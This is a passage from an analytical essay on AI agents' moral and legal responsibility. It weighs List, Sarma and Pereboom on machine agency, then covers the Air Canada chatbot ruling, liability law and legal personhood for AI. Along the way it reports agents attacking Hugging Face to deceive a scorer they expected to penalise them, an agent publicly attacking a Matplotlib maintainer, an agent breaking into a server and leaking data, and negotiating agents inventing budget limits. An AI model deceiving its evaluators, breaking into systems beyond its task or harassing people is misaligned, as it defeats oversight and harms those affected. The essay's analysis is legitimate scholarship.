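List answers the objection that a computer's circuits allow only one result by arguing that possibilities depend on the level of description. Several outcomes may be consistent with a description of the system's goals and beliefs, even if only one is consistent with a complete description of its circuits. These alternatives could be called a product of our ignorance about the details, but the same could be said of a person's alternatives, given her brain cells, and List thinks that the sciences of human behaviour cannot do without alternatives at the level of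 the person. People who believe that physical determinism rules out human free will won't accept this reply, but their objection isn't specific to machines.

The attack on Hugging Face fits List's conditions quite well. Hundreds of agents went to great trouble when they already had the codes, which is hard to understand without knowing that they had a false belief about the scorer. That belief explains the attack much as a false rumour explains a run on a bank. One could test whether the belief made the difference by repeating the exercise and telling the agents how OpenAI would score them. If they then simply handed in their codes, List's third condition would be much better supported.

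List does not claim that any existing AI system has free will, and he does not think free will requires consciousness. He thinks a responsible agent needs moral cognition as well as free will, and that most animals largely lack moral cognition, even if apes have free will. On this view, Duane could have killed Lola freely without being to blame. The AI agents know far more about morality than Duane did, in that they can apply words like "unethical" to roughly the right acts. But a psychopath can do that too, and List says little about what moral cognition involves, so it is unclear whether this ability is enough.

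### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

Sarma thinks the agents' skill with moral language is irrelevant, because no norm can govern a system of this kind. To follow a norm, an agent must treat some limits as absolute instead of weighing them against other goods. It must also be able to stop before crossing one, even if continuing would produce a better result by its own measure.

Sarma argues that a language model trained in the usual way can bear no responsibility, and that all responsibility falls on the people who design, deploy and operate it. In this training, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and gives each answer a single score. Training then adjusts the first model to raise its expected score. Honesty, politeness and safety all end up on one scale, and a refusal, in Sarma's account, is just the output that scored best.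 If accuracy is worth 100 points, Sarma says, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of something else.

People often cross limits they recognize. The poisoner knew that killing was wrong and did it anyway to avoid a financial loss. The agent that noted a limit and then crossed it because its task was impossible is therefore a weaker example than it seems.

Sarma considers the objection that humans are optimisers too, since evolution shaped us to reproduce. Sarma replies that although evolution built our minds, people act on the desires and abilities it left them with and do not calculate their reproductive prospects at every step. They can therefore stop when they reach a limit. In an AI system, according to Sarma, maximisation determines every step.

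This answer defends humans well, but it seems to defend language models too. A trained model does not normally calculate its reward at every step. The scores shaped its internal settings during training, and the finished model uses those settings to work out which words are likely to come next. The scores therefore shaped the model's behaviour roughly as reproductive success shaped ours. The fact that training used scores does not settle whether it produced anything that could stop the model for a moral reason.

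One can describe almost any process that ends in one act as selecting the option with the highest value, so Sarma could call choosing likely words a kind of maximising. Some neuroscientists describe the whole brain as minimising a single quantity, and Sarma replies that such descriptions are too flexible to settle whether people follow norms. For the same reason, describing a machine as maximising doesn't settle whether it follows norms.

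The demand for absolute limits is also a problem because many human agents don't meet it. Most people would lie to save a life, and a strict utilitarian treats no limit as absolute, yet it would be strange to conclude that utilitarians are not agents. Sarma can reply that they have the capacity to stop and don't use it. However, Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks this capacity but can never show that it has it. A machine that gives way under pressure then counts as lacking the capacity, while a human who does the same counts as having a lapse. The argument about evolution does not justify this difference in treatment.

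So the argument, if applied consistently, either excludes many humans or fails to exclude machines. Sarma has a stronger case in warning that a trained reluctance may fail under enough opposing pressure, and the transcripts contain many examples of this.

### Motives that came from the makers

Even if the agents could follow norms, their motives would still have come from OpenAI, and it may seem unfair to blame anything for motives that somebody else gave it. The philosopher Derk Pereboom developed the best-known version of this objection in *Living without Free Will* (2001), though he was arguing against human responsibility.

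Pereboom tells four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's thinking from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens. In every version, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Most people would not blame him in the first version. Pereboom finds no difference between one version and the next that would make Plum responsible, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

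Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He argues that if the ordinary Plum is responsible and the differences between the two don't matter, then the manipulated Plum is responsible too, provided the neuroscientists left all his abilities intact. Others look for a difference that does matter. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an act be the agent's own, and they think a person makes the process his own over time by coming to see himself as a fair target for blame.

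The agents' training seems closest to the second and third stories. Pereboom's neuroscientists make Plum selfish on purpose, though, while OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anybody. This difference affects what the makers are guilty of, but it is hard to see why it should affect the agent's responsibility. If the neuroscientists had made Plum selfish by accident, his mind would have been the same.

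A more promising difference is that an adult with a bad upbringing has usually had some chance to reconsider his motives after they formed, because he has spent years among people who object to what he does. List is right that nobody controls the whole process that forms their character, and that it would be absurd to require this. A fair chance to reconsider is a much weaker requirement, and most adults meet it. The agents ran for hours or days, and hardly anyone they dealt with in that time objected to the attack. Ordinarily, nothing an agent learns while running changes the underlying model. Wallace's point about fairness therefore has some force here, even if the agents understood what they were doing.

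The objection does not settle the matter on its own, because if it holds at all, it also applies to the poisoner. Nor does it excuse OpenAI. A company is responsible for how it trains a model whether or not the model is to blame, just as JoJo's father is to blame for how he raised his son whether or not JoJo is to blame for the torture.

### The model, the copy or the group

Anyone who wants to blame the AI has to say which thing they are blaming. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a single unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is a large set of numbers that many computers can run at once, and each agent was a separate running copy with its own task. List says that free will would belong to the whole system that makes choices, not to the computer underneath, but that still leaves several candidates.

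Blaming the model has some advantages, because the model lasts, OpenAI can retrain it, and its tendencies made the attack likely. But the agent that refused to join probably ran on the same model as most of the attackers. If the model is to blame for the attack, it presumably also deserves credit for the refusal, which makes it difficult to say what the model did. It seems better to think of the model as something like a character the agents share, which explains why they acted as they did without being the one that acted.

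The running copy is a better candidate to hold responsible for the individual acts. Each copy had its own information, gave itself a name and wrote down its own reasons. Some signed their messages with a secret key so that others could not impersonate them. The copies also had a rudimentary practice of answering to one another, though not to Hugging Face. One admitted that it had accidentally posted as somebody else.

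Responsibility is hard to assign to copies because they do not last long. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time left, and the newer one called it a predecessor. If the notes had included a plan to deceive somebody, it would be unclear whether the second agent inherited any guilt. A nurse who takes over a ward at night and reads the previous nurse's notes becomes responsible for what she does with that information, but not for earlier mistakes. The same rule seems right for copies, however similar they are.

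No copy carried out the whole attack, though. The group had coordinators, a division of labour and a system of vetoes, and Wijk and colleagues think it achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have achieved alone. By List and Pettit's conditions for group agency, it had some ability to judge its options and choose between them, as it did when it dropped the plan to email a researcher. But its rules were only a few days old and agents often ignored them. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. PG&E had lasting policies and officers who could speak for it, whereas the agents were more like a crowd with a few organisers. When a large number of them stopped running early on 12 July, most of the activity stopped too.

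Nobody can question the agents about this now. The copies have stopped, and OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it either. As with the poisoner who dies before his trial, this does not settle what the agents could have understood at the time. But it leaves a record of them talking to each other as the main evidence about whether they could have answered to Hugging Face.

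An earlier incident, in February 2026, involved only one agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, rejected code that the agent had submitted. The agent published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI. It later posted an apology. An anonymous person who claimed to run the agent said they had not told it to write the attack, although they had given it written instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

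It is clearer here what acted, since the agent had one public identity and one operator. The post also expressed something more like ill will than indifference, because it was about Shambaugh, while the agents in July had no particular interest in the people at Hugging Face. But a model can write an angry post or a humble apology when the situation calls for one. The apology would mean more if the agent kept a record of it and, because of it, left the next volunteer who rejected its code alone.

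## A chatbot blamed by its owner

The person who claimed to run the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh denied telling it to do so. Air Canada went further when a chatbot on its website misled a grieving passenger, arguing that the airline was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

### The bereavement fare

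Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt, who needed to fly there from Vancouver, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's answer that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after the journey.

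Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full price for both flights and applied for a refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* and many other accounts wrongly attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline.

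He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been more like an employee, since employers generally have to pay for careless mistakes their staff make at work.

Moffatt won the claim for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that a company carelessly gave false or misleading information to someone it owed a duty of care, and that the person reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its website. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

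The chatbot would do badly on the six questions. It produced the statement, but nothing in the decision suggests that it knew the statement was false, could understand that misleading a mourner is wrong, or could have refrained for that reason. Air Canada had the duty to be accurate, and an employee had to answer Moffatt's complaint. None of this affected the result, because Rivers only had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

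### Paying for harm without finding a culprit

Negligence works well when one company controls the system and the mistake is easy to foresee, but it is harder to apply to AI agents. The Business Times describes an agent that had to book its user into a class at midnight. The server holding her data was down for maintenance, so the agent broke into it and leaked other people's personal information. One company had trained the model, another had built its tools and a third had put it into service. Each could say it had been careful with its own part and could not have foreseen the break-in. To prove negligence, the people whose information leaked would need logs and code they had no way of getting.

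A company might also argue that the AI system's own decision, rather than anything the company did, caused the harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) was written to stop this argument. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm".

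The law stops defendants from blaming the AI, but they can still dispute what caused the harm, blame another person or company, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Unforeseeability was always a more serious argument than blaming the AI. According to an article on Mondaq, the law does not create strict liability, so the claimant usually still has to prove carelessness.

Under product liability, the claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that this is difficult to apply to software in the United States because courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service instead of a product. This is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued a chatbot company after he became deeply attached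 to one of its chatbots and took his own life. A federal court in Florida let several of her claims go ahead, including some about the product's design, without deciding whether they were true.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to treat software, including AI systems, as a product. It also helps claimants who cannot see inside the system. According to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025), it includes duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that a product was defective, and it extends liability to software updates. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

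The directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it covers injuries and damage to property or data but not purely financial losses. It would not help Hugging Face either, since only individuals can claim compensation.

Under liability without fault, a company that tests its agents well should cause fewer accidents and so pay less, which gives it a reason to test even if no court ever looks at its procedures. The Business Times makes the common objection that a company may see no point in testing properly if it has to pay however careful it was. This seems wrong as a general rule, but the objection is stronger when insurance covers the whole cost and the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same.

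### Why crimes are harder

These rules decide who pays, and someone can owe money without having done anything wrong. A criminal conviction condemns the offender, and most crimes require mens rea. This has become a practical problem, as McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* reports growing calls to hold AI companies legally responsible after their models hacked companies and meddled with government websites without the makers' knowledge.

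Laws against hacking usually apply to people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. An employee who did to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did would probably have committed a crime. But nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, and a court cannot try the agents. The break-in may therefore be a criminal act for which no one is criminally responsible, which is the legal form of the responsibility gap.

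One response is to broaden what counts as intention. A shipowner who blows up his ship for the insurance money, knowing that the crew will drown, legally intends their deaths even if he would prefer them to survive. Lawyers call this oblique or indirect intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses Ashton's proposal to use it against the developers of AI systems. But the shipowner is practically certain that people will die, and developers are seldom that certain about what a system will do.

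Recklessness, which prosecutors attributed to PG&E, fits better because it does not require certainty. Gervais and Nay would have courts examine the decision to release a system rather than the moment it did harm. They add that a company should not benefit from refusing to test its system, since courts already treat people who deliberately avoid learning something as if they knew it. Under this approach, the same accident may be treated as more serious if it happens later. A developer whose agents broke out of a test environment in 2024 could perhaps say it had not expected this, but one that ran the same test after July 2026 without better safeguards could hardly say so.

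### Inferring intent from what a system does

Intent also matters outside criminal law, for example in claims for fraud. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, a faulty trading program made cryptocurrency deals at about 250 times the market rate. According to The Business Times, the court looked at what the programmer had intended. This approach worked because the program always followed its instructions exactly, but the programmer of an AI agent may have had no intention about what the agent eventually did.

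Gervais and Nay think that courts can solve this without deciding whether machines have minds. Nobody can observe a human defendant's intentions either, so courts infer them from conduct, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own. American law also allows a business to make a binding contract through software even if no employee looked at the deal. Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional where this serves a particular legal purpose, and then attribute the conduct to a person or company. They list five factors:

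1. **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system went beyond its instructions in choosing what to do.
2. **Goal persistence:** whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
3. **Inducement of reliance:** whether its makers designed it to win people's trust or affection.
4. **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
5. **Deployment context:** whether it worked in a risky field, such as medicine, or with vulnerable people, such as children.

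They also report two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small server while the software around it kept failing. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the goal in 50 trials. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. These results are suggestive, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results with little human guidance. Both experiments need repeating by people who check the results themselves.

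Only the first two factors are evidence of anything like intent. If nobody can explain why a system did something, that may be a good reason to make its owner prove they were careful, but it does not suggest that the system did it on purpose. A chatbot's mistake is no more deliberate because the user is a child. Gervais and Nay could accept this, because they regard legal intent as a way of allocating responsibility, not as a fact about minds. But then "intentional" partly means that somebody ought to pay, and it would be clearer to say that.

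The proposal is most useful for civil claims. Suppose a company's agent lies about its budget, and the other side accepts a worse price as a result. The company could be liable for the lie even though no employee had thought of it, much as it would be if a salesman had lied. The proposal adds less in criminal law, because Gervais and Nay refuse to treat the system's apparent purpose as a human's guilty mind. The prosecution would still have to prove that some person or company had been reckless. Evidence of the agent's behavior would help only by showing what its makers must have known.

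### A dog and its owner

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want the law to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs and their wild relatives. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their framework, which sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them.

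| | With an accountable owner | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull, such as a system that controls a car | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

Weinstock compares AI agents to animals and classes New York City's MyCity chatbot as a Pomeranian. The chatbot gave business owners bad legal advice, including that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled. Under Weinstock's scheme, the city would have to correct such mistakes and compensate anyone they harmed. Agents classed as pit bulls need closer regulation, people can mostly tolerate foxes, and governments should keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions.

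The comparison with animals is sensible, since owners have long had to pay for harm done by animals that nobody thought guilty. But Gervais and Nay point out that people design AI systems in a way they do not design animals. A dog owner can blame some of what the dog does on its nature, whereas a developer chose the training that gave the agent its tendencies. The developer therefore matters more than a dog's breeder does, and may matter more than the AI system's owner. The traditional leniency towards owners who had no reason to expect a bite would also be riskier with AI, because a faulty system running as thousands of copies could harm a thousand people before anyone noticed.

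The most difficult class is the wolf, a system with no owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which Harvard Magazine mentions as one version of this scenario, had an owner with plenty of money, so they were pit bulls that had escaped. Treating every escaped system as ownerless would reward companies for losing control of their systems.

### A tool or a legal person

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website, which is close to treating it as a tool. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) defends this approach for more capable systems too, and warns that software does not become an agent in the legal sense just because it acts like one. The approach keeps people responsible for what they make and use. Its drawback is that users do not always decide what an AI agent does, whereas someone who picks up a hammer normally decides what it will hit. The woman who wanted a place in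 the midnight class did not decide that her agent would break into a server, and it would be unfair to treat her as if she had. Courts can avoid this unfairness by asking who was able to prevent the harm, which calling the agent a tool does not settle.

Other scholars would let an AI system own assets and pay for harm out of them, which would make it a legal person. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn baby has only the first, while a company has both. Neither requires moral agency. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons". In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed the "algorithmic corporation",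 or A-corp, which would give AI agents a company-like legal identity so that people could identify which AI had done something and take legal action against it.

The best argument for legal personhood concerns agents that, like wolves, have no owner. Such an agent might pay for its own computers with money it earns by trading, and cheat a pensioner out of his savings. The person who launched it may have died or be impossible to trace. If the law treats every agent as a tool or a dog, for which an owner must answer, the pensioner has nobody to sue, even though the agent still controls an account containing his money. If the agent were a legal person, he could sue it and a court could order payment from the account. The court would not need to believe that the agent had a mind, just as it does not need to believe that a company has one before making it pay a debt.

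This shows that victims need a way to reach the money, but there may be simpler ways to do that. A legislature could let courts seize the account directly, as the Crown once seized carts that had run people over. Weinstock also mentions compensation funds and insurance pools paid for by the industry.

The main objection is that legal personhood would help developers escape blame. A developer could put each risky agent in a separate legal person with a few thousand dollars, keep the profits, and let the agent go bankrupt when it harmed someone. Gervais and Nay add that AI systems can change into "different" persons. Supporters could answer that the law should require adequate insurance and keep developers liable for their own carelessness. These rules would be good, but the stricter they are, the less legal personhood adds. It would still be useful mainly for agents without owners, and whoever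 launches such an agent is unlikely to register it.

Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have barred AI systems from legal personhood. The Idaho and Utah laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. The bans may be easier to get around than they look. According to Gervais and Nay, several states' laws already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human supervision. The company is then the legal person, and the AI system only makes its decisions.

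### Whether penalties could work

Even if an AI system could be a defendant, it is unclear what a penalty would do to it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) consider this problem in government offices. Officials follow rules partly because they want to keep their jobs, income and freedom, and nobody can switch off these wants because they are a lasting part of being human. A developer can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but the operator or a hacker can just as easily remove the response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. Schmitz and Bryson accept that people can take a faulty system offline, but they say that calling this responsibility is like calling it responsibility when someone swats a fly.

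*How to Count AIs* replies that penalties do not need to hurt to work. An agent pursues goals, so it may change its behaviour if certain acts make those goals harder to reach, even if it wants and fears nothing in the ordinary sense. This seems right. A chess program protects its queen without dreading the loss, and a trading agent that needed money to reach its goal could avoid fines in the same way.

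But the reply does not address the owner's ability to edit the agent. If he profits from its risky trades, he can adjust it to ignore fines, and the law would then have to threaten him instead. Managers can also persuade a company to treat fines as a normal cost, but they cannot remove their own fear of prison. *The Static Agent Assumption* also objects that the A-corp proposal depends on agents that last. A fine next month would not deter a copy that will stop running in an hour.

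Penalties might also encourage deception. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive the scorer because they expected a penalty. People hide offences too, so this is not a reason to abandon penalties, but a penalty works only if somebody can detect the offence.

Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only humans should count as moral agents. This goes further than their argument allows, for much the same reason that Schlick's account failed. A poisoner with a week to live may be impossible to deter, but he is still to blame. Their argument better supports the claim that AI systems are unsuitable for jobs in which institutions rely on penalties to keep people honest.

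Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if people wrongly treat something as a moral agent and so lose sight of who is responsible. Air Canada's argument would have created one if Rivers had accepted it. To prevent ethics sinks, Schmitz and Bryson want clear lines of human accountability and people who can check that the system is working. An Air Canada employee could have found the contradiction by clicking on the link in the chatbot's answer, without knowing how the chatbot worked.
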